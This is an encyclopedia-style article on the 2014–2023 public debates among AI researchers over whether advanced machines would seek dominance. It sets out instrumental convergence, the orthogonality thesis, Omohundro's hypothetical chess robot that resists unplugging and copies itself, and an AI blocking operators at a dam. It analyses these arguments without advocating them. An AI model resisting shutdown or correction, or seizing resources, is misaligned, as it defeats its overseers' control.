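# Public debates among AI researchers over Terminator scenarios and machine dominance, 2014–2023

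## What the dispute was about, and the ideas it started from

Between 2014 and 2023 a number of AI researchers, joined by a psychologist, a physicist and a few others, argued in public about whether advanced machines would try to take control from people or wipe them out. Those who thought the idea foolish usually called it the Terminator scenario, after the 1984 film in which a defence computer turns on humanity. They held that anyone who feared it was projecting human drives onto machines. Their opponents answered that the danger needs no human drives, only a goal and the ability to pursue it. The argument ran through press interviews, a magazine essay, a long Facebook thread, several blogs and a staged debate in Toronto. Eight people carried most of it:

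- Yann LeCun ran AI research at Facebook from late 2013, became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018 and taught at New York University throughout. He was the most persistent critic of the Terminator scenario.
- Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, wrote an essay against it with LeCun in 2019.
- Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, was LeCun's chief opponent.
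- Yoshua Bengio, professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of the Mila institute, mediated between them in 2019 and later moved towards Russell's side.
- Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made the case from evolution for not worrying.
- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, questioned what the worried side meant by intelligence.
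- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded in 2014 to work on large-scale risks. He argued that the danger was real.
- Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT and from 2016 at the University of Texas at Austin, debated Pinker in 2022, as he was starting a leave at OpenAI.

### Two rival inferences

The exchanges rested on two short arguments. In the evolutionary inference, people compete for rank and control because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Machines come from engineers and have no such ancestry, so they will not seek dominance unless somebody deliberately builds the urge in. LeCun gave the BBC a version of this argument when he said that nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. A magazine passage reported the remark, and he later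 pasted that passage into the Facebook thread that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves.

The instrumental inference starts from an agent's goals. Continuing to run and having resources are "instrumental" because they are useful as means to almost any goal. An agent may therefore resist people who try to stop it or take its resources, even if nobody gave it an urge to resist. Russell's stock example, in the same passage, was a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

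The two arguments conflict less directly than the debaters often thought. The argument from evolution assumes, usually without saying so, that natural selection is the only possible source of dominance-like behaviour. Without that assumption, it is like arguing that aeroplanes do not fly because birds got their wings from evolution and aeroplanes did not evolve. Russell's side proposed another source of such behaviour, so it did not need to deny anything LeCun or Pinker said about where human ambition comes from.

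But the instrumental inference also has unstated conditions. It holds only if the machine plans ahead in a world that includes its own off switch, and if nothing in its objective or surroundings makes resisting shutdown a bad choice. It is much harder to tell whether real machines would meet those conditions than whether they would have a dominance drive (a built-in desire to rank above or control others).

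### Objectives, agents and decision processes

Two technical terms recur in the dispute. An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train a system to maximize or minimize. For a photo-labelling program, it might be the number of wrong labels, which training reduces. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, as a chess program chooses moves to win.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions in a world of states, with chance transitions and rewards. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the states could be its position and the list of dirty rooms, the actions its movements, the chance a wheel that slips one time in twenty, and the reward one point per cleaned room. To solve an MDP is to find the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average. The value V of a state s is then

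V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where P is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Survival appears nowhere in the formula. It matters only if the modeller includes a state called "switched off" from which no more reward comes, and an action that changes the chance of landing there. If the model has no such state, or no such action, the best rule will never protect the switch.

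### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to show that a system with a harmless goal need not be harmless. He picked about the least menacing machine available, a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave on the paper in March 2008, he predicted that without very careful design the robot would resist unplugging, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea a more guarded form and the name that stuck, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) took it to a general readership. Put together, their argument goes like this:

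1. An agent has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses actions by how much they help.
2. Once somebody switches the agent off, it can do nothing more for the goal. For most goals that reach into the future, staying on improves the odds of success.
3. If somebody rewrites the goal, the agent will afterwards work for something else. By the standard of the present goal that is a loss, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.
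4. Better reasoning, better technology, and more matter, energy, space and time help with almost any goal.
5. Steps 2 to 4 barely depend on what the goal is. Agents with very different final goals therefore have reasons to pursue the same subgoals.
6. The better an agent is at working out means to ends, the more likely it is to notice these reasons and act on them.
7. People can switch machines off and rewrite them, and people hold resources. The shared subgoals can thus set an agent against people towards whom it has no hostility.

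Omohundro and Bostrom both listed exceptions to the idea that an agent will try to preserve its goals. One of Omohundro's is an agent whose goal is about the goal itself, such as keeping its own stored goal set to zero for as long as possible. Bostrom's include an agent that openly changes its goals so that trading partners can trust its promises.

Omohundro and Bostrom disagreed about how far the pressure towards consistency goes. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics: an agent that does not act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) leaves itself open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up petrol without ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro thought a machine able to rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws,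 so almost all advanced systems would end up resembling the rational agent of the textbooks. Bostrom doubted that the theorem supports such a broad conclusion. An agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel and sometimes resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Omohundro had meant only a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A reader who saw the phrase "AI drives" without that explanation could easily think Omohundro was attributing instincts to software, an idea LeCun kept rejecting in the later debate.

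Omohundro's claim is worded more strongly than Bostrom's. He expected sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" to show these tendencies unless the tendencies were counteracted. That is a large exception, and it leaves room for LeCun's later reply that engineers would of course counteract them. Bostrom claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals across a wide range of goals and situations. Neither claim includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which also depends on whether anybody builds such an agent and whether it would succeed against human opposition.

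An agent can also have a reason to do something but stronger reasons not to. Suppose a chess robot expects to win fifty more games if its owner leaves it on, and none if the owner unplugs it. An action that cuts the chance of unplugging by ten percentage points is worth five wins. The robot should take it only if it expects to lose fewer than five wins by doing so, counting the risk that the owner finds out and reacts badly. Bostrom accepted the general point. He wrote that agents without the technology to gather resources easily, or with competitors of similar power, may not benefit from grabbing more. His alarming conclusion, that an agent would expand without limit, applies to one with no serious rival. He thought even a modest goal could lead such an agent to expand this way. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to check and recheck the count.

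Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objected instead to step 1, arguing that an optimisation algorithm has no meaning outside the search space its designers define for it. An ordinary chess program searches only board positions, so it cannot consider being unplugged. The argument is right about such programs, and it counts against Omohundro's habit of talking as if playing chess well were enough to make a machine dangerous. It has less force against the machine he had in mind, a robot whose model of the world includes its owner and the plug.

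### The orthogonality thesis

Besides instrumental convergence, which concerns the means of achieving goals, Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He allowed small exceptions, since a very unintelligent system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

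Bostrom's orthogonality thesis depends on his definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, which is all the thesis requires. Bostrom thought the thesis would hold even if people discovered objective moral truths, because a machine might plan very well without being able to grasp them. Anyone who thinks real intelligence includes judgement about which goals are worth having will reject his definition before considering the thesis.

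The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and doesn't establish which goals machines will probably have. Bostrom separately predicted that giving a machine a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be technically easier than giving it human values. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect engineers to succeed in giving machines human values.

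LeCun and Zador came close to asserting the thesis themselves. In 2019 they argued mainly that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, which is what one would expect if intelligence and goals vary independently. They found this reassuring, but Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, that an intelligent machine need not be kind. His argument for danger also required instrumental convergence and a further premise. Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, noted in 2012 that he defended two theses openly and left another implicit, and traced the danger to "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that are not benign.

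### An earlier warning about anthropomorphism

The sceptics' main charge was anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to things that lack them, and they applied it to several traits over the years. Writers on AI risk had made the same charge well before 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, devoted the first numbered section of his draft chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" to it. The chapter appeared in 2008 in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

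Yudkowsky's best-known example of people attributing human traits to nonhuman minds is an old science-fiction magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake without noticing, and cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said firmly that God can be in many places at once, then retold stories about God as if he could be in only one. Another group heard matching stories about a superintelligent computer named Uncomp and humanised it too, though less.

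Yudkowsky applied the warning to frightening and hopeful predictions alike, objecting both to the claim that AIs will attack with "marching robot armies" and to the claim that they will cure cancer. He argued that people who make either claim infer what a machine will do from what it could do, without considering its motives. He thought the range of possible minds was so wide that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia, so no forecast about "AIs" in general could be reliable. In 2012, Bostrom reprinted the magazine-cover passage under the heading "Avoiding anthropomorphism" and added that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, reproduction or reputation.

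Writers on AI risk had already rejected the hate-filled robot of the films. In a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published with his own replies, Yudkowsky argued that an AI does not need to hate you to hurt you, because a machine with the goal of making paperclips could use your atoms. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the surrounding statements had too much jargon for him to judge.

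A sceptic could fairly apply a test from Yudkowsky's chapter to the instrumental argument. Yudkowsky wrote that the magazine artist, if told that an insect would prefer insects, may invent a neutral-sounding reason why advanced insects would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. The artist would still be assuming human tastes, with a justification added. The sceptic could ask whether instrumental convergence likewise started from the film's killer robot and added the decision theory afterwards. The steps of the argument pass this test reasonably well, since they refer to goals, means and odds and to nothing in human psychology. Omohundro's presentation of them does worse. His lecture describes the chess robot as behaving like a "human sociopath", and describes a machine that feels nauseous at the thought of altering its own code because its designers have tried to prevent it.

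In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he wrote that critics had told him for years that he was anthropomorphising, or that his argument applied only to evolved systems. He replied that it covers anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, committees, insect hives and bacteria. These examples weaken his reply to the objection about evolution, because bacteria and insects evolved, and companies and committees consist of people who did. None of them can show what a goal would do in a machine with no evolutionary past.

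## 2014–2018: The first public exchanges

### The warnings of 2014

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published their article, *Stephen Hawking*, in *The Independent* in May 2014, about two months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, wrote it with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that such a machine might keep improving its own design. They imagined it outsmarting financial markets, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

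The article describes what a machine could do but doesn't explain why it would do any of it, the mistake Yudkowsky had warned about in 2006. Readers had to find that explanation in Omohundro or Bostrom.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told a symposium at MIT that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind, as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. In the same remarks, he compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*.

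Bostrom's argument did not involve malice, though the image of a demon implied it. In December 2014, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a World Economic Forum essay, tried to correct this impression. The danger it described was a machine that would wipe people out as a side effect, not one that would "wake up" and want them dead. By then, several well-known researchers had already responded to the demon image.

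### Brooks and Ng: too early to worry

Rodney Brooks (2014), in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, told everyone to relax about AI. Brooks, a roboticist whose former company, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the alarm came from people in technology who did not work on AI. He argued that to be dangerous in the way they feared, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools that could outdo human ones, enough insight into people to outwit them, and an intention to do harm. He said deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI, provided none of these. For example, a network that picks out cats in videos does not understand what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

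He used the Roomba as his main example because he thought it had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, avoids stairs, and circles over a dirty patch for as long as its sensor detects the sound of grit in the airflow. But it treats a person as one more obstacle, and it has no concept of a house or of any connection between the people who live there and the dirt.

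The example supports Brooks's argument about ability better than his argument about intention. A machine that cannot tell a person from a table leg can injure someone without intending to, and Bostrom and Russell had that kind of harm in mind. But their scenario also required a machine that understands people well enough to stop them from switching it off, and in 2014 nobody had anything close to one.

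Brooks expected the work to take centuries. He pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for over a hundred years before a researcher at MIT got one to land on a branch, and that faster computers alone had not solved the problem. He thought that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years. In the same essay he cited a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI. They had found that experts predicted no better than amateurs, and that both groups strongly tended to name a date 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that nobody knows how long it will take. That is a fair reading, but it casts as much doubt on his own estimate of centuries as on predictions of twenty years.

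Brooks (2015) returned to the subject the next year in *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, blaming bad forecasts on people who see a machine perform one task well and assume it has the broad competence of a human who can do that task. Like LeCun, Brooks was criticizing anthropomorphism, but he focused on the abilities people attribute to machines rather than the drives.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted remark of the period. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that hundreds of years from now, colonists on Mars might be dying of pollution and someone might ask how he could have failed to care about them, but that nobody could do anything productive about it today. He later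 gave a shorter version of the comparison on the question-and-answer site Quora, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, adding that we have not even landed on the planet yet.

Ng gave a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was remote. Translation programs had by then been trained on practically all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn by a very different algorithm, which nobody had found. He was more worried about jobs, and at a summit in San Francisco that year he described widespread unemployment as the worst case, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015).

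Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars combines two claims, that the problem is far away and that early work on it would be useless. A commenter in the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") objected that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on now, so the analogy assumes its own conclusion. Hawking and colleagues had used a similar kind of analogy to argue the opposite, asking readers to imagine a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They doubted that anyone would reply "OK, call us when you get here". Overpopulation builds up slowly and in plain view, whereas the aliens would arrive at a set time and be more powerful than their hosts. Each comparison is persuasive only to readers who already agree that AI would resemble the threat it describes.

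The World Economic Forum writers had a better reply to arguments like Ng's. They did not expect human-level machines within twenty years either, but they thought making such machines safe would probably take several decades of research, so a distant arrival date alone did not justify waiting. If the machines are sixty years away and the research takes forty, it has to start within twenty. Ng would be right to leave the problem alone if the machines were three hundred years away, but nobody in 2015 had good evidence for either timeline.

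### Lanier and Russell on Edge

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, thought the whole conversation was misconceived. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) is an hour-long talk he gave to John Brockman, editor of the science website Edge. Brockman posted it on 14 November and invited others to comment in up to 500 words. Brooks, Pinker and Russell were among those who did.

Lanier liked AI techniques but disliked the story that they would lead to a new creature that surpasses people and takes over. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. He considered the story a religious idea in technical language, with an end of days and a being to hold in awe, and he thought it did harm whether people welcomed the creature or dreaded it. In his view, it led to overpromising, then to disappointment and lost funding. He also thought it made people too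 ready to accept what software recommended, when nobody could tell whether a recommendation engine was measuring their tastes or shaping them.

Lanier's most developed example was machine translation. The programs match new text against examples from millions of human translators. Because slang and current events change, companies have to gather fresh examples every day, and nobody pays the translators for them. Lanier argued that presenting the result as a freestanding artificial mind hides the translators' contribution, and compared this to telling labourers that a pyramid serves a god when it serves an elite.

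Lanier discussed machines destroying people only near the end. He imagined that somebody had worked out how to 3-D print a cheap assassination drone. In one version, teenagers or terrorists make swarms of them and kill at random. In the other, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same. Lanier thought the difference hardly mattered, because the damage comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. Society would have to control the drones in either case, and he thought talk about autonomous algorithms let the technology industry avoid that awkward political job.

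Lanier was largely right about drones, but his argument is weaker when the operator can keep finding new actuators. A government might stop the teenagers by restricting one kind of printer, but that would not help much against a program that foresees the restriction and has other plans. Lanier answered that no such program existed and that worrying about one was speculation, which brings the dispute back to timing.

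Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", appeared later that month. He began by addressing Brooks by name, arguing that a discovery can follow an authority's "impossible" within hours, rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell used the example only to show that confident claims of impossibility are unsafe, and he acknowledged that none of this proved AI would end the world. One case from physics also cannot show that AI is close to a breakthrough, and it took Szilard more than five years to get from his idea to demonstrating the uranium reaction in March 1939.

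He then agreed with the sceptics that many arguments for alarm were unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. He complained that many of the Edge contributors had rebutted these arguments and ignored those of Omohundro and Bostrom. His real concern was a machine that makes very good decisions in pursuit of a badly written objective. He argued that the objective may not match human values, which are hard to define, and he expected a sufficiently capable system to have the subgoals Omohundro had described.

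Russell also gave a mathematical explanation of why a slightly wrong objective could have terrible results. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program divides ten units of river water between a farm and a village, and its owner has told it only to maximise the harvest. Here *n* is 2 and *k* is 1. If every extra unit helps the crops a little, the program sends all ten to the farm and none to the village. This happens because the farm and the village share a river. If the village had a well that was no use to the farm, draining it would not increase the harvest, so the program would leave it alone. Russell's "often" allows for such exceptions, and much of his disagreement with the sceptics was about how common they would be for an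 advanced machine.

Russell responded to Lanier's point about actuators only in passing, remarking that a capable machine might have the Internet, billions of screens and most of our infrastructure at its disposal. This is a reasonable answer, since people have already built those actuators and will not give them up. He did not address Lanier's points about unpaid translators and recommendation engines.

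He proposed changing the aim of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He called this the value alignment problem, and thought engineers would have to solve it even for fairly unintelligent machines that work around people. He expected it to become an ordinary part of the field, as containment is in nuclear fusion research, and he rejected regulation of basic research as infeasible and misdirected. Some readers objected to the word "provably" because people's values conflict and nobody has a mathematical definition of them from which a proof could start.

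On 18 November, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation under a newer name, had posted its own reply, *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI guessed that several contributors had not yet had time to read *Superintelligence*, and acknowledged that they might have been answering arguments they had heard from other people. The latter was quite likely after Musk's remarks at MIT.

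### Etzioni's survey of AAAI Fellows

Both sides also argued about who was entitled to an opinion. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, notes that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, then turns to people who were, starting with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought that expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. His objection answers the fear of a machine that invents its own goals, but not the fear of one that pursues an assigned goal too effectively. Others responded with lists of eminent researchers who were worried.

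Etzioni then tried to replace the lists with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it anonymously on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reproduces the single question. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence came first: a mind far cleverer than the most gifted people at nearly everything, from science to social skills and wisdom in general. The question followed: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

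| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale. Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, rather than whether it was a threat. He had then treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore as a vote against worrying. Russell had given that answer in the survey himself, so he was counted among the experts who supposedly saw no threat, even though he had warned of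 the danger in *The Independent*. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore any catastrophic risk from climate change more than 25 years ahead.

They also denied that the survey contradicted Bostrom. He had written that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near, and he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. More than half of those experts had thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50 per cent, which was consistent with the answers from Etzioni's Fellows. Bostrom had also asked about harm. Among respondents drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half gave at least a 15 per cent chance that the effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe.

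Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument about what the survey measured, because a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2060 and was terrified of it would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it. Their own figure combines bad outcomes with catastrophic ones, so it does not show how many researchers feared extinction. They joked that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable, but 60 of the 80 Fellows who responded had only said when they expected it, and another 113 did not respond.

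In his response of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not address the complaint about his survey question, and defended the survey as "unique data".

### LeCun before 2019

LeCun had been arguing with Musk in private since the autumn of 2014, when Musk made his demon remark. On 19 November, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, where LeCun and others from Facebook tried to talk Musk out of his fears. LeCun later told The New York Times that Musk had said at the dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous" (*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018).

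LeCun's position at that stage seems to have been close to Ng's, though milder. According to a commenter in the forum thread about Ng, LeCun said in a video that human-level AI was not near, that Musk was right to expect important issues when it came near, and that people should talk about them but not yet act.

LeCun's remark to the BBC about human drives implied a different argument, that even a very advanced machine would be no threat unless somebody gave it the urge to be one. Maureen Dowd contrasted the remark with Russell's coffee robot in a long *Vanity Fair* article on Musk, which Fortune (2017) recommended to its readers that March. Of the four drives LeCun had listed, Russell's example directly answers self-preservation, and Omohundro's point about resources extends it to power. The example doesn't make hunger plausible in a machine, but nobody on Russell's side was predicting that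 machines would feel it.

Later in 2017 LeCun told the technology site The Verge that Terminator pictures used to accompany every article on AI, that there were now fewer of them, and that this was a good thing. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* jokingly treated his comments as a request to stop using such pictures, and refused it. LeCun also said that in general intelligence "we're not even close to a rat", and that AI carried real dangers, though none in the immediate or even medium term.

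LeCun appeared with Tegmark on a panel at the World Science Festival in New York in 2018. In the transcript of the World Science Festival's *Teach Your Robots Well*, he describes the Terminator scenario as the trap of assuming that an intelligent machine will have all the other human characteristics. He said that even among people, the desire to take over does not go with intelligence. He argued that those in charge are not always the cleverest, and that someone who cannot manage alone has more reason to want to be chief. He thought the desire was "correlated with testosterone probably". He also mentioned orangutans as clever animals with no urge to conquer, according to AiPT!'s *[WSF18] 'Teach Your Robots Well'* (2018).

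Tegmark, whose institute existed largely because of such worries, said he completely agreed that "the Terminator stuff is silly". Later in the discussion he added that machine consciousness was irrelevant to the danger, since a person running from a heat-seeking missile does not care whether it feels anything. He had two reservations. The first was that intelligence gives power, so a company that replaced 40,000 engineers with 40,000 faster AIs could soon become enormously powerful, under owners nobody had elected. The second was that machines that can do everything people can do might also design better machines, and end up far ahead of us. LeCun's point about drives does not address either reservation, because the first is about people and the second is about how capable machines might become, not why they would use their abilities against anyone.

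LeCun also said on the panel that he did not believe anyone could build a truly autonomous intelligent machine without emotions, and that such a machine would have "some intrinsic drive that makes them wake up every morning". This is in tension with his BBC remark but does not contradict it, because the drive need not be a human one. But he was now describing a machine that decides for itself what to do, and the absence of hunger and testosterone does not determine how it would treat a person who tried to switch it off.

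## 2014–2020: Steven Pinker's argument about dominance and the replies to it

When LeCun told the 2018 panel that the desire to take over had more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, Steven Pinker had been making a similar case for four years. Pinker made this argument briefly in his 2014 comment on Lanier's talk, then at more length in his 2015 answer to Edge's question about machines that think. He returned to it in the chapter on existential threats in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Popular Science adapted the chapter's pages on AI as *We're told to fear robots*.

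Pinker argued that people who fear AI project the psychology of an aggressive male onto it, and that intelligence helps a machine reach goals but does not give it any. He also said that a machine intelligent enough to take over would not misread its instructions, and that engineers test machines and build in safeguards. His claim about goals conflicts with his claim about misreading.

### The alpha male

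In the 2014 comment, which MIRI quoted in its reply, Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters or massacre bystanders. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection, which had shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one primate species. He thought it telling that many technology prophets never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but not wanting to dominate.

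Pinker's argument is mainly about why people believe smarter machines would dominate us, and it could be true even if that belief were correct. It works best against arguments from precedent. Some people reason that humans wiped out the dodo and European colonists subjugated indigenous peoples, so a smarter machine would do the same to us. Pinker replied in 2018 that jet planes have surpassed eagles at flying, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and seize our cattle.

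Pinker's claim about dominance has little force against a forecast that does not rely on rivalry. MIRI replied in November 2014 that it feared AIs would wipe people out because this was the most effective way to satisfy almost any goal, not because they would want to. That overstates the case, since a machine whose only goal is to win one chess game by a set date has little to gain from killing people. But the danger MIRI described requires no urge to dominate. Pinker took up a similar worry in his 2015 essay, that an AI might pursue one goal, such as commandeering energy, so cleverly that it overrode others, such as human safety. He answered that engineers would have time to design precautions, an argument that does not depend on his claim about male psychology.

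The science writer Michael Shermer cited Pinker's 2015 essay to support his view that an "evil" superintelligence would need traits such as vengeance and competitiveness, which no programmer would bother to include. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists disputed the assumption that a machine must have emotions or consciousness to threaten anyone.

### Intelligence without goals

Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and said that the goals are extraneous to it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis rests on almost the same definition. Pinker recognised this when he debated Russell in June 2020 on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He called the thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way of referring to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence.

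The two sides drew opposite conclusions from this shared idea because each combined it with a different premise. Pinker assumed that a machine would dominate people only if domination were one of its goals. In his view, designers choose the goals and have no reason to choose that one. Bostrom assumed that controlling people can help a machine achieve goals that have nothing to do with control. He concluded from the shared idea that more intelligence would not fix a bad goal.

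If a machine runs a dam with the single goal of keeping the water at a set level, Pinker would be right that it has no lust for power, however clever it becomes. Bostrom would be right that a cleverer version gives no more weight to the town downstream and is better at finding ways to stop the operators from interfering. Both statements are compatible with the independence of goals and intelligence, so that independence doesn't show which matters more.

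In the 2018 text, Pinker wrote that a designed intelligence "could just as easily" think like a shmoo, one of the cartoonist Al Capp's altruistic, blob-shaped creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat. He meant that conquest is not inevitable, and the orthogonality thesis supports him. But if an altruistic AI and a conquering one are equally possible, the outcome depends on how accurately designers can specify the altruistic one, which is the problem Russell had been writing about since 2014.

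### Too clever to misunderstand

By 2018 Pinker thought that evil robots had become too kitschy to take seriously and that a new story had replaced them. It was based on King Midas and the genie who grants three wishes. In this story, a machine carries out the goal people give it literally. It floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip to maximise happiness.

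Pinker called these scenarios self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to design an omnipotent machine but "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine must also be brilliant enough to rewire brains yet prone to elementary misunderstandings. He argued that intelligence consists of abilities such as choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means, so these are not extras that engineers might forget to install. He wrote that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

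This confuses understanding what people want with being motivated by it. A con man has to understand what his victim wants, and understanding it better lets him steal more. The machine at the dam might correctly predict that everyone in the town would object to drowning, but if it chooses its actions only by their effect on the water level, the prediction won't change what it does. Unlike the robot in *Get Smart*, which misunderstands an order, the machine could drown the town without misunderstanding anything.

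Pinker's view of goals leads to the same conclusion. If being smart does not imply wanting any particular thing, it does not imply wanting what one's owner meant. A machine can only balance the goals it has, so if none of them concerns the town, it has no conflict to resolve.

Pinker has a better case when the machine takes orders in ordinary language and its builders have already made it try to do what the speaker intends. A better grasp of meaning would then lead to better behaviour. But the builders have to do that first, as Russell objected on the podcast. He complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. With that definition the danger disappears, Russell said, and the question becomes how to create such a machine.

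### Testing and safeguards

In 2015 Pinker wrote that it was bizarre to think roboticists would not build in safeguards as they went along. The common sense that went into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars would be enough, without a new moral philosophy. He expected roboticists to have plenty of time because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", with people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He wrote that human-level AI had always been said to be 15 to 25 years away, and still was.

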